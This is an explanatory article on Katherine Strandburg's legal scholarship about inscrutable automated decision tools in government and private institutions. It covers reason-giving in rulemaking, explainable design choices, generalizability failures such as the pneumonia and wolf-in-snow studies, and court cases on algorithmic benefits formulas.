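# Katherine Strandburg's work on automated decision tools and accountability

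## What problem does Strandburg's work address?

Katherine J. Strandburg is a law professor at New York University (NYU) who writes on privacy, patents and the law's response to new technology. Between 2019 and 2021 she published several works, some with co-authors, about institutions that use machine learning models nobody can interpret to decide people's cases. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) profile *Katherine Strandburg*, she took a doctorate at Cornell in 1984, worked as a research physicist at Argonne National Laboratory and finished law school at Chicago in 1995. She then clerked for a federal appeals judge, practised at the firm Jenner & Block and taught at DePaul University before moving to NYU, where she now holds the Pauline Newman chair. Her physics research dealt with emergent and collective phenomena, and the Engelberg Center's *Katherine J. Strandburg*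 lists that training among the influences on her legal work.

She is also faculty director of the Information Law Institute, NYU's academic centre for the study of law and emerging information technologies. Two conferences there covered many of the topics of the later publications. In April 2017 lawyers, computer scientists and people from industry met for NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Explanations* (2017) to discuss when decision makers should have to give an explanation that is meaningful to people, either to those affected or to society at large. Strandburg spoke on the opening panel about the reasons for requiring explanations. In November 2018 she, Rochelle Dreyfuss and Julia Powles organised NYU School of Law's *Conference on Trade Secrets and Algorithmic Systems* (2018). Participants examined whether developers need trade secrecy as an incentive to build decision tools, and how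 that secrecy affects competition and accountability.

### Models that people cannot read

An automated decision tool is software that institutions use to decide individual cases or to help decide them. Strandburg's 2019 essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, lists the fields where officials and firms were using or considering such tools: pretrial detention, sentencing, child welfare, credit, hiring and tax audits. Institutions hope the tools will make decisions more consistent, reduce bias and lower costs. Strandburg cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who found that machine learning could cut the jailed population by 42 percent without an increase in crime. She contrasts this with a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped, which showed bias against women after its developers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

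To see what training means, suppose a county wants help deciding whom to release before trial and has files on 50,000 people whom judges released. From each file, a developer takes the person's age, number of earlier arrests, current charge, and whether they had a job. These facts are called features. The developer also records whether police arrested the person again before trial, which is the outcome variable. The training program starts with an arbitrary formula, uses it to guess the outcome in every file, measures how far off the guesses are, and adjusts the formula slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the adjustments stop helping. The final formula is the model, and a judge can enter a new defendant's features to get an estimated chance of rearrest.

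A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime if released, but the county's files may record only arrests for any crime, which Strandburg calls a loose and biased proxy. Developers often have to settle for "found data", which somebody collected for another purpose.

Anyone can read a finished formula that adds two points for each earlier arrest and subtracts one for having a job. But a formula might instead have 300 features and thousands of conditions. For example, having a job might lower the estimate only for defendants under 25 who have lived at one address for a year. A reader could see every step but could not keep them all in mind together. Strandburg writes that the workings of deep learning models, which pass the features through many layers of calculation, cannot be expressed as an equation, a decision tree or a graph. That is not strictly true, since a neural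 network is an equation, but it has too many terms for a reader to understand. Developers accept that their formulas are harder to understand because a more complicated formula can always fit the training data more closely. However, a close fit to old cases does not guarantee generalizability, which means good results on unfamiliar cases.

Strandburg takes her definition of the problem from Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. For them a model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". They name four mathematical properties that make a model easier or harder to follow:

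- Linearity: a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount.
- Monotonicity: raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction.
- Continuity: a small change in an input never makes the output jump.
- Dimensionality: the number of variables, which people can picture on a graph only up to three.

By their modest test, a person understands a model if they can work out in their head what it would do with a given input. If nobody can do this, the model is inscrutable.

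Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from two problems that people often confuse with it. A firm may keep a model secret, or its code may mean nothing to a reader without training in programming. Neither problem is unique to machine learning, and publishing an inscrutable model, even to experts, would not make it any easier to understand. A model can also be readable but still baffling. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm's example of marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat at breakfast, a rule that is easy to follow even though nobody can say why it should work.

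### The right to explanation

Before 2019, most writing on this problem concerned the explanation an institution owes the decision subject, the person whose case it decides. The main example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires organisations that make certain automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

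Scholars disagreed fiercely about whether these provisions amounted to a "right to explanation". The articles do not mention an explanation of the individual decision. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed, while Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles found one in the wording about meaningful information.

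The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since largely upheld the right to an explanation, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient, and an expert appointed by a second court thought she should have the formula and the values the firm had assigned to her. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation "must enable the data subject to understand and challenge the automated decision". The firm need not disclose the whole algorithm. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reads the judgment as allowing a firm to tell people how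 much different data about them would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a court or authority, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

Such an answer could be useful to the customer, but nobody could tell from it whether the firm had picked a sensible outcome variable or whether the score deserves the weight that phone companies give it. Some scholars had already criticized the whole debate on these grounds. Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg discusses, argued that institutions should justify their choices about machine learning to regulators and other public bodies with real powers, instead of explaining the technology to individuals. Selbst and Barocas likewise wanted developers to document how they built a model and which alternatives they rejected, since a description of the model alone seldom shows whether its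 rules are defensible.

### From one decision maker to many

Strandburg accepts the turn towards public accountability but thinks it doesn't go far enough. She uses two diagrams to show why. The first has three parties: a decision maker, a decision subject, and the public with its oversight bodies. The decision maker explains each outcome to its subject and, separately, the design of the tool to the public. Strandburg combined the two strands of the existing debate to make this diagram, so it is more a foil for her argument than any one scholar's theory.

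The second diagram replaces the single decision maker with several roles. Agenda setters fix the system's goals, a rulemaker turns the goals into decision criteria, and an adjudicator applies the criteria to particular cases. The diagram also includes reviewing authorities and the decision subjects. In the bail example, a legislature decides that courts should detain only people who are dangerous or likely to flee. A state agency chooses a scoring tool and tells judges how to use it. A judge decides whether to detain a particular defendant, and a higher court may review the decision. Strandburg counts the public as the ultimate agenda setter for government, so the defendant is both a decision subject and, as a citizen, one of the agenda setters. The scheme also fits many private institutions. At a bank, for example, the directors set the lending goals, the risk department writes the criteria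 and the loan officers apply them.

Splitting up the work calls for more explanation partly because of the principal–agent problem from economics. Someone who delegates a task (the principal) cannot easily see whether the person who carries it out (the agent) has done it properly, and the agent may have other aims. The law of agency deals with this partly by requiring agents to tell their principals what the principals would want to know. Each further delegation creates another principal and agent, so the legislature needs an account from the government agency, and that agency needs to know what its judges are doing.

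Explanations also matter for coordination, which Strandburg thinks scholars have undervalued. People who share a task need explanations from one another even when everyone is honest and diligent. For example, a judge who hears that a defendant has just found work needs to know whether the score already reflects the job, to avoid counting it twice. When the tool is inscrutable, the agency may be unable to say how much the job mattered, and a vendor's confidentiality agreement can make explanation even harder. The problem therefore affects every exchange in the second diagram, including those that decision subjects never see.

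Strandburg credits Danielle Citron's earlier article "Technological Due Process" (2008) with pioneering work on public accountability. Strandburg's essay adds attention to the people inside the system, above all the rulemaker, who has to choose the criteria before there is any case to explain.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers divide decision criteria into rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts count and how, while a standard leaves the adjudicator to judge which facts matter and how heavily. For example, "do not drive above 65 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. Rules are predictable, consistent and easy to apply, and they let experts settle technical matters once for everybody. Standards adapt better to unforeseen circumstances.

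Most real systems mix the two, and Strandburg gives several American examples. In many states, a driver whose blood alcohol is above a fixed threshold automatically counts as intoxicated, while below the threshold the court weighs the evidence of impairment. Some speed laws create a presumption that driving above the limit is unsafe, with narrow exceptions for emergencies. The federal sentencing guidelines are written as rules, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges must calculate the guideline sentence and may then depart from it.

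An automated tool is at the far end of this range. It treats the same inputs the same way each time, and a fact that is not among its features cannot affect its output. Machine learning might produce rules fine-grained enough to settle questions that adjudicators used to decide by judgment. But according to Strandburg, rulemakers must then decide at the outset which criteria to automate and which to leave to people, a boundary that drafters of ordinary written rules can often leave vague. Rulemakers also need a combination scheme, which tells adjudicators how to weigh the tool's output against everything else they know.

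### The duty to give reasons in American law

Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because officials are opaque and prone to bias and error. Defenders of automated tools often defend them by saying that human decision makers are opaque too, since nobody can see inside a judge's head, but she thinks this misses the point of asking for reasons. Nobody expects the reasons to record exactly what an official thought, and when an institution decides, there is no single mind whose thoughts they could record. She draws on lawyers' long experience of holding opaque decision makers accountable.

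The US Constitution bars government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". The requirements vary with the case, and officials do not always have to give reasons, but Strandburg describes reason-giving as the least common denominator of those requirements.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 supplies the details for most federal agencies. Agencies usually make regulations through notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, along with the important data, its reasoning and the legal authority for the rule. The public may then comment, and the agency must consider the comments. With the final rule, it publishes the facts it relied on, its answers to the major criticisms and its reasons for rejecting other options. It must also explain any later change to the rule. The data, analysis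 and reasons from this process form the rulemaking record.

A court reads that record if someone challenges the rule. Judges can strike down a regulation that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but they seldom know enough about air pollution or car safety to say whether the agency got the substance right, so they test its reasoning instead. Lawyers call this hard look review. A rule can fail because the agency's logic was inconsistent, it gave no evidence for a conclusion, or it ignored an important aspect of the problem. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Agencies know that a court may review their rules this way, so they have a motive to make rules they can defend on paper.

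Strandburg's essay describes courts as deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute under the doctrine of *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, but agencies still have a duty to give reasons.

Critics say that well-funded interests dominate notice and comment, and the studies Strandburg collects have mixed findings. Marissa Martino Golden found in 1998 that no individual citizen had commented on any of eight rules from the federal environmental and road safety agencies. In 2005, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that individuals had sent between 72 and 99 percent of the comments in three other proceedings, though in two of them nearly all of these were form letters. Strandburg puts some faith in citizens' groups, which can build expertise without much money. She also notes that the people decision tools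 affect are individuals with little influence, unlike the powerful companies in the usual story of agencies captured by industry.

The Act also covers only part of her subject. Agencies can issue internal procedures, guidance and policy statements without notice and comment, and might try to adopt a scoring tool that way. The federal Act doesn't govern state and local bodies, which make most decisions about bail and child welfare, or private firms, which make most of those about credit and most jobs. Strandburg expressly leaves aside the question of when the law requires an explanation of an automated tool. She uses the terms "rulemaking" and "adjudication" loosely, and draws on administrative law for ideas about what giving reasons achieves in a system where many people share a decision.

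## How can an agency give reasons for a rule that nobody can read?

Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are black boxes too, so that opacity doesn't excuse an agency from giving them. It is a good argument against demanding a full account of a model's inner workings, since no official could give such an account of their own thinking. But an agency still has to justify its choice of the model. Strandburg therefore asks what giving reasons achieves when people write rules, and how much of that remains when part of the rule is inscrutable.

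### What reasons achieve

People who have to explain a rule tend to write a better one, which Strandburg calls the "show your work" phenomenon. Writing out an argument exposes gaps and contradictions, and a group that must agree on one explanation has to discuss its differences. Officials who expect critics to read the explanation also have a motive to avoid looking sloppy or biased. Even insincere reasons help, because an official who wants to favour a friend's company must find a public justification that fits the facts.

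Agenda setters need a rulemaker's reasons in order to check its work. They look for bias, conflicts of interest, lack of effort and honest mistakes, such as failing to consider a type of case. Reasons also help the people who write a rule to coordinate, because the file that an agency prepares for a court also informs its own staff while they work.

The last function of giving reasons is to show respect for citizens. Strandburg draws on the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argues that officials who exercise power without giving reasons treat people as objects. Citizens also need reasons in order to campaign against a rule, and minorities need them to notice when a rule ignores their interests. This argument is weaker for private firms, since a loan applicant has no right to set a bank's goals. But firms must obey laws against discrimination and fraud, and some customers can demand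 explanations by threatening to go elsewhere.

### What an agency can still explain

The only part of a machine learning tool that resists explanation is the path from the features to the prediction. People make all the choices around it. Strandburg lists five of these choices as explainable components, which belong to the rule itself and which an agency can state in words. Take again the county that trains a model on the files of 50,000 released defendants. It might publish the following:

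| Explainable component | What the county would publish | What a critic could say |
|---|---|---|
| Split between automated and other criteria | The tool assesses danger to the public, and the judge assesses the risk of flight | Danger also depends on facts that only come out at a hearing |
| Definition of the criterion the tool assesses | The chance that a released defendant will commit a serious crime before trial | The county has not said which crimes are serious |
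| Definition of the outcome variable | Any arrest before trial | An arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for armed robbery |
| Definitions of the features | Age, earlier arrests, current charge and employment | Earlier arrests partly reflect where police patrol |
| Combination scheme | A score above 30 percent creates a presumption of detention, which the judge may reject | The judge cannot tell which facts the score already reflects |

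The outcome variable matters most here. Suppose one defendant has a 40 percent chance of being arrested again, almost always for something minor, and a 1 percent chance of committing a serious crime. Another has a 15 percent chance of arrest but a 5 percent chance of committing a serious crime. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly would recommend detaining the first defendant and releasing the second, although the second is five times as likely to commit the kind of crime the judge fears. A critic could spot this problem without knowing anything about the model, by comparing the published definitions of the outcome the tool predicts and the outcome the judge wants to prevent.

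Other choices do not appear in the rule but can go into the rulemaking record. These include where the training data came from, whom the data describe, which algorithm and settings the developers chose, how they tested the model and what results they considered good enough. The county could keep 10,000 files out of training, test the model on them and report the errors separately for different groups. The record would also show that the files cover only people judges released. But the files record arrests, so the test would compare predictions with arrests, and a model could pass it easily and still give judges the wrong ranking. The public therefore needs the definitions as well as the test results.

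Strandburg thinks that with this information, reasons can still serve much of their usual purpose. Developers can explain all their design choices, though they have less motive to do so when an agency buys a finished product under a confidentiality agreement. Advocacy groups that know the subject can criticise the components. They may need data scientists to help them assess the test results, but she expects the larger groups to find that help, as breast cancer patients' groups found sympathetic scientists. Smaller groups may struggle to keep up with the number of tools.

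Coordination becomes harder, because data scientists and bail experts may know little about each other's fields. Strandburg compares data scientists to empirical economists, who also need to understand the subject they are modelling. She recommends that large agencies hire at least one data scientist and suggests, more tentatively, that small ones share a centre of expertise. She expects the effect on respect for citizens to depend on the decision and its stakes, and warns that citizens may reject some uses however well a model performs. The biggest loss is that nobody can read the rule and imagine the unusual cases where it would go wrong.

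### Between a ban and a pretence

Strandburg proposes that agencies publish all five components as the text of the rule, for public comment. The rulemaking record would include a summary of the training data, its sources, the validation methods and the results. The individual files would normally stay confidential to protect privacy, and an agency could sometimes keep technical settings secret.

Strandburg considers and rejects two alternatives, the first of which is a general ban on inscrutable models. When an agency publishes an ordinary rule, readers can work out how it would treat any case they can think of. Nobody can do this with an inscrutable model, so if the law requires it, agencies cannot put such models into their rules. Strandburg accepts this result for some decisions, but she fears that a general ban would backfire, because agencies want these tools and both they and the courts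 might decide that the duty to explain does not apply. A ban would also give up whatever benefits the tools bring. She offers little direct evidence for her prediction about how officials would respond.

The second alternative is to pretend that the tools are not rules, which Strandburg suspects is closer to what already happens. As an example of courts treating scores as a kind of factual evidence, she cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing. But a scoring tool applies the same fixed criteria to everybody, unlike a witness giving evidence about one defendant. She thinks pretending is worse than a ban, since the public loses even the explanations that an agency could easily give.

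Strandburg does not settle when the law requires an explanation, so an agency could accept everything she says about the five components and still deny that it has to publish them.

### Is existing law enough?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is less worried about current law. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, his report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, finds no intrinsic legal barrier to these tools. It compares them with human officials, who get tired, forget things and have their own biases. In the usual due process test, courts weigh the private interests at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so an accurate, inexpensive tool should do well. The public could examine the main design choices through comments, hearings and peer review.

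Coglianese thinks an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how the algorithm was meant to work and showing that it does. An inspector can fine a food company for storing food too warm without understanding how thermometers work, as long as the thermometer is accurate. The analogy is weaker for the county's tool. People agree on what temperature is, and an inspector can check one thermometer against another. The tool measures the chance of arrest, which the county has chosen to treat as danger, so it could work as designed and still mislead the judge.

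In practice, Strandburg and Coglianese ask for similar information, since Coglianese also expects agencies to disclose an algorithm's objective and show that they have validated it. They differ mainly on the purpose of disclosure, which Coglianese sees largely as a way to defend a decision in court. Strandburg would make the outcome variable part of the published rule, so that people could object to it before anyone's case depended on it.

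*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, agrees that agencies can probably satisfy the courts by describing how they designed, trained and tested a model, but warns that they could do so too easily. In one hypothetical case, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of ingredients, chemical structure and method of delivery will harm children, and the FDA demands extra testing for them without knowing why the combination would be dangerous. A court could confirm that the FDA had built the model carefully, but not that this rule made sense. Similarly, if a statute required the agency to consider three factors, the agency could feed all three into the model, which might then put 99.99 percent of the weight on two of them.

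The note also questions whether courts should defer to agencies here as much as Coglianese expects. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science. But the FDA's field is medicine, and it may know less about building models than a computer scientist who comments on a rule. These criticisms also apply to Strandburg's rulemaking record, because it contains the same kind of evidence about design and testing. The note suggests that agencies publish annual reports on a model's error rates and odd results, and that the public be able to challenge the model's continued use.

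### Testing tools after adoption

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose a more direct test, which they call prospective benchmarking. An agency that adopts a tool would have its staff decide a random sample of new cases without it, then compare the results. For example, the Social Security Administration uses a program called Insight to look for errors in draft decisions on disability benefits, and could switch it off for some cases chosen at random.

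Random choice matters because other comparisons can mislead. Social Security had tried to evaluate another tool, which groups similar cases together, by comparing offices that volunteered to use it with offices that refused. If the volunteers made fewer errors, that might have been because they had keener managers.

In the bail example, judges would decide perhaps one case in twenty without seeing a score. The county could then compare how many people went to jail in each group of cases and how many serious crimes followed. It would need many cases. If 2 percent of defendants commit a serious crime before trial, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, and a count of 25 could easily be due to chance. The county would also have to record serious crimes separately, since a comparison based on all arrests would repeat the original mistake. Benchmarking can show whether a tool improves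 a given result, but people still have to choose the right result to measure, and Strandburg's published definitions would let the public argue about that choice.

Engstrom and Ho add that regular samples would reveal when a model had become outdated, give agencies a standard to hold contractors to and keep staff in practice. They acknowledge that staff who are used to a tool may look only for the errors it normally flags, so their decisions are no longer an independent check. Others may work unusually hard to make the tool look bad, or copy its usual decisions to make it look good. Engstrom and Ho suggest having experienced reviewers work in teams. They doubt that agencies will do any of this voluntarily, because agencies prefer to advertise their successes, and they discuss having Congress, the courts or the President require it.

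### Do agencies treat their tools as rules?

Under federal law, an agency must put a tool through notice and comment only if the tool counts as a "legislative rule" rather than an internal procedure or guidance. According to Engstrom and Ho, courts consider whether a rule binds the agency's staff, whether it changes people's rights and how much it adds to existing law, but apply these tests unpredictably. In *McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its model for predicting hazardous waste was only one of many tools it used. A federal appeals court still required notice and comment, even though the agency kept some discretion. The case suggests that an agency can't always avoid the requirement by leaving the final decision to a person.

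Even when an agency gives notice, it may reveal very little. In 2006, Social Security proposed using a model to identify disability claims that were very likely to succeed, so that staff could approve them faster. The notice said only that the model would use such factors as medical history, treatment and clinical signs to find claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability. Under Strandburg's proposal, the agency would have had to properly define the features and the outcome variable and provide the test results. Engstrom and Ho would not require notice and comment for every tool, since the process is slow and some programs merely sort paperwork. They think it is more appropriate when a tool leaves staff little discretion or affects who gets benefits.

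Some states have skipped the process altogether. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2020) describe a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules the public had never had a chance to comment on. The system cut off breast cancer patients from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.

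The best-documented dispute took place in Arkansas, where nurses used to decide how much help disabled people on Medicaid needed at home. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula that sorted people into "resource utilization groups". Recipients alleged that it cut their hours of care by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), in which the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. The formula was not a machine learning model, and a legal aid lawyer obtained it as a 21-page printout. Even so, Calo and Citron report that officials admitted in a separate federal case that they did not know how it worked. It had reduced one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". If the state had published its definition of "foot problems", a reader might well have asked how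 it applied to someone missing a foot.

In May 2018 a state trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not given proper notice of its new method. According to the department's website, he found that the notice had failed to mention the method's specific nature and significance. Griffen barred the department from using the formula anywhere in the state until it had properly adopted a rule. He thus treated the change of formula as something the public had a right to hear about, but did not decide whether the formula was any good. Engstrom and Ho see this reliance on a procedural fault as a sign that courts and litigants are poorly equipped to examine such tools.

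Legislators approved an emergency rule within the same week that let the department continue, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt, but the newspaper reports that the state's Supreme Court overturned this five to two because the emergency rule complied with his order. A legislative panel also cleared rules that would let the department use the algorithm again, after disabled people had testified that it left them with too little care. The trial court eventually found that the department had properly adopted a new rule and lifted the ban. In April 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal as moot, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The recipients had won proper notice and a chance to be heard, but they did not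 get a ruling on whether the formula measured their needs.

Agencies can also change policy by altering software that their staff must use. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the possible recommendations of a risk assessment tool without formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert also describes how Social Security altered a program that its disability examiners must use, to stop them from mistakenly applying a particular rule. This is a weaker example of policy change, because the alteration may only have enforced existing law.

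Talbert proposes requiring disclosure when a system meets three conditions: officials are required to use it for decisions about protected interests such as benefits or liberty, it limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them, and it shapes the official record that courts later read. Agencies would then have to consider whether major changes need notice and comment. Talbert cites no court that has adopted this test.

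Federal policy has moved towards internal checks. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. This includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. These checks would produce much of the information that Strandburg wants in the rulemaking record. But the memorandum does not require notice and comment for each tool, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system.

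## What is lost when nobody can read the rule?

Strandburg discusses why it is hard to foresee how an inscrutable tool will treat unusual cases under the heading of generalizability. In *Generalizability*, Nay and Strandburg (2019) call a tool generalizable to the extent that its outputs on new cases are as correct as its outputs on the data used to create it. They wrote the chapter because scholars had paid much more attention to whether decision tools were fair, accountable and transparent than to whether they would work on new cases.

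How well a model generalizes depends on the training process, the available data and how predictable the outcome is. For example, whether a defendant commits a serious crime next month may depend on a chance quarrel that nobody could predict from any data. Strandburg's essay lists several ways a model that fits its training data can still fail. Circumstances may change, or the outcome variable may be a worse proxy for some groups than for others. The features may leave out something important, or the developers may have tuned the model so closely to the training data that it reproduces chance patterns.

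### Why there is no score for unseen cases

Developers usually test a model on files they kept out of its training. Spelda and Stritecky, of Charles University in Prague, describe this as the only experimental method on which machine learning rests. Such a test can show that a model has merely memorised its training files, but the test files come from the same source and share the same peculiarities.

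In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly, but only 57 percent of a new set of web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would have got 50 percent right. The posts contained clues, such as authors' names, that didn't help with the web pages. After the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained the model, it did worse on the test posts (89 percent) but better on the web pages (69 percent), so anyone who relied on the test scores would have chosen the worse model.

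The researchers could measure this failure only because they had collected the web pages. An agency can also check its predictions as new cases come in, but by then it has already decided some of them. Strandburg says no computational metric for generalizability exists, because generalizability depends on cases that nobody has seen yet.

Prediction is hard in law because circumstances keep changing. *The Un-Modeled World* (2025), a paper on the limits of machine learning in law, uses the board game go as a comparison. If the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it could retrain. The paper cites the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who holds that machine learning needs a regular pattern to learn and a stable context. In the bail example, the context would change if police stopped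 arresting people for possessing cannabis, because a record without arrests would no longer mean the same thing.

### Reading a rule to find its mistakes

Lawyers have long complained that fixed rules fail in circumstances nobody foresaw. Institutions usually guard against this by having rulemakers read a draft and try to imagine cases where it would go wrong, and by letting adjudicators depart from the rule when such a case arises. Strandburg argues that inscrutable models weaken both safeguards.

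If a draft rule requires judges to detain anyone who missed a court date in the past year, a reader will soon think of a defendant who missed court because they were in hospital. Nobody can find such exceptions by reading an inscrutable model.

Strandburg illustrates this with two studies, one of which involves a model for telling wolves from dogs. In her account, the model worked on its training photographs but failed on a larger set, because nearly all the wolves in the training photographs were standing in snow. Nearly everyone recognised the problem after seeing approximate explanations of the model's logic. The original experiment, also by Ribeiro and colleagues, is weaker evidence than this suggests, because they deliberately created the flaw. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model labelled the animal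 a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The researchers showed ten of these predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the researchers' own method. LIME hides patches of a picture, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple formula to the results to show which patches mattered most. Afterwards, only three students trusted the model, and 25 mentioned the snow.

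The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked a second time. Relying on snow was also an easy flaw to recognise, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf, but an odd combination of facts in a bail file might mean nothing to anyone.

*LIMEtree* (2020) raises a further doubt about LIME. It hides a patch of an image by painting over it, and the result depends on the colour used. Snow painted in its own average colour still looks like snow, so the prediction may hardly change even if the model relies on the snow.

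### The pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an unintended flaw. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another program produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that followed this rule might have sent home the patients who most needed that treatment.

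Testing the model on records set aside from the same data would not have revealed the danger, since the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The project team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. For example, if pregnant women also received prompt treatment, a network might rate them as safe to send home.

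The team instead chose logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each feature, although it was somewhat less accurate. On one dataset, a neural network would rank a patient who died above one who survived about 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the formula.

A bail tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose judges detained most people charged with armed robbery and released only those with unusually reassuring circumstances, which the files did not record. Few of those released would commit another crime, so the model might treat an armed robbery charge as a sign that a defendant was safe to release. Testing the model on other released defendants would make this mistake look correct.

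Strandburg describes the readable pneumonia model as less accurate than the inscrutable one. That was true of the readable rules from the 1990s, but the 2015 paper reports a readable model that loses little or no accuracy. Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their new model adds up 56 terms, and people can view each one as a graph or heat map of how one or two features affect the risk. On the ranking measure above, it scored 85.7 percent, against 84.6 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary, describes the new model as equal in accuracy to the best of the old neural networks. The researchers also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and their readable model practically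 tied with the best unreadable one.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care too. Doctors can delete or redraw a graph they think is misleading, but whether they should depends on the model's purpose. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without it.

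These results suggest that an agency with ordinary records about people should try a readable model first, then explain what it would gain from an inscrutable one. Strandburg mentions research on accurate readable models, but mostly assumes that making a rule readable means losing some accuracy. She leaves it to agenda setters, including the public where appropriate, to decide whether readability is worth that loss.

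Strandburg thought in 2019 that approximate explanations of models that remain inscrutable might never replace reading a rule. Opacity was still central to the legal debate in 2026. Cox writes in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that one of the strongest arguments for a right to a human decision is that AI is becoming more opaque and cannot give the right sort of explanation. Cox doubts this argument and notes the rival view that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

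### When should a judge overrule the tool?

The other safeguard is an adjudicator who notices when a rule does not fit the case. How much the adjudicator must understand depends on the combination scheme. A court can apply a blood alcohol limit without knowing why legislators chose it, because a driver is either over the limit or not. But judges may depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, and Strandburg argues that they cannot sensibly decide whether to do so without knowing the basis for the suggested sentence, because it may already reflect the fact that makes them consider departing.

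In the bail example, a score above 30 percent creates a presumption of detention, which the judge may reject. Suppose a defendant scores 36 percent and has three earlier arrests, all from one month when he was homeless. The judge thinks these arrests reveal little about him now. If a readable formula added four percentage points for each arrest, the judge could subtract 12 and get 24 percent, which is below the threshold. With an inscrutable model, the judge couldn't tell whether the arrests added 20 points or none.

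Strandburg's essay draws on her 2021 chapter about adjudicators, *Adjudicating with Inscrutable Decision Rules*, to argue that inscrutability leaves rulemakers with fewer workable ways to combine a score with an adjudicator's judgment. They could make the score binding, but then adjudicators could not correct its mistakes. They could also limit what the score decides. For instance, a strong disability claim that Social Security's fast-track model misses can still succeed through the ordinary process.

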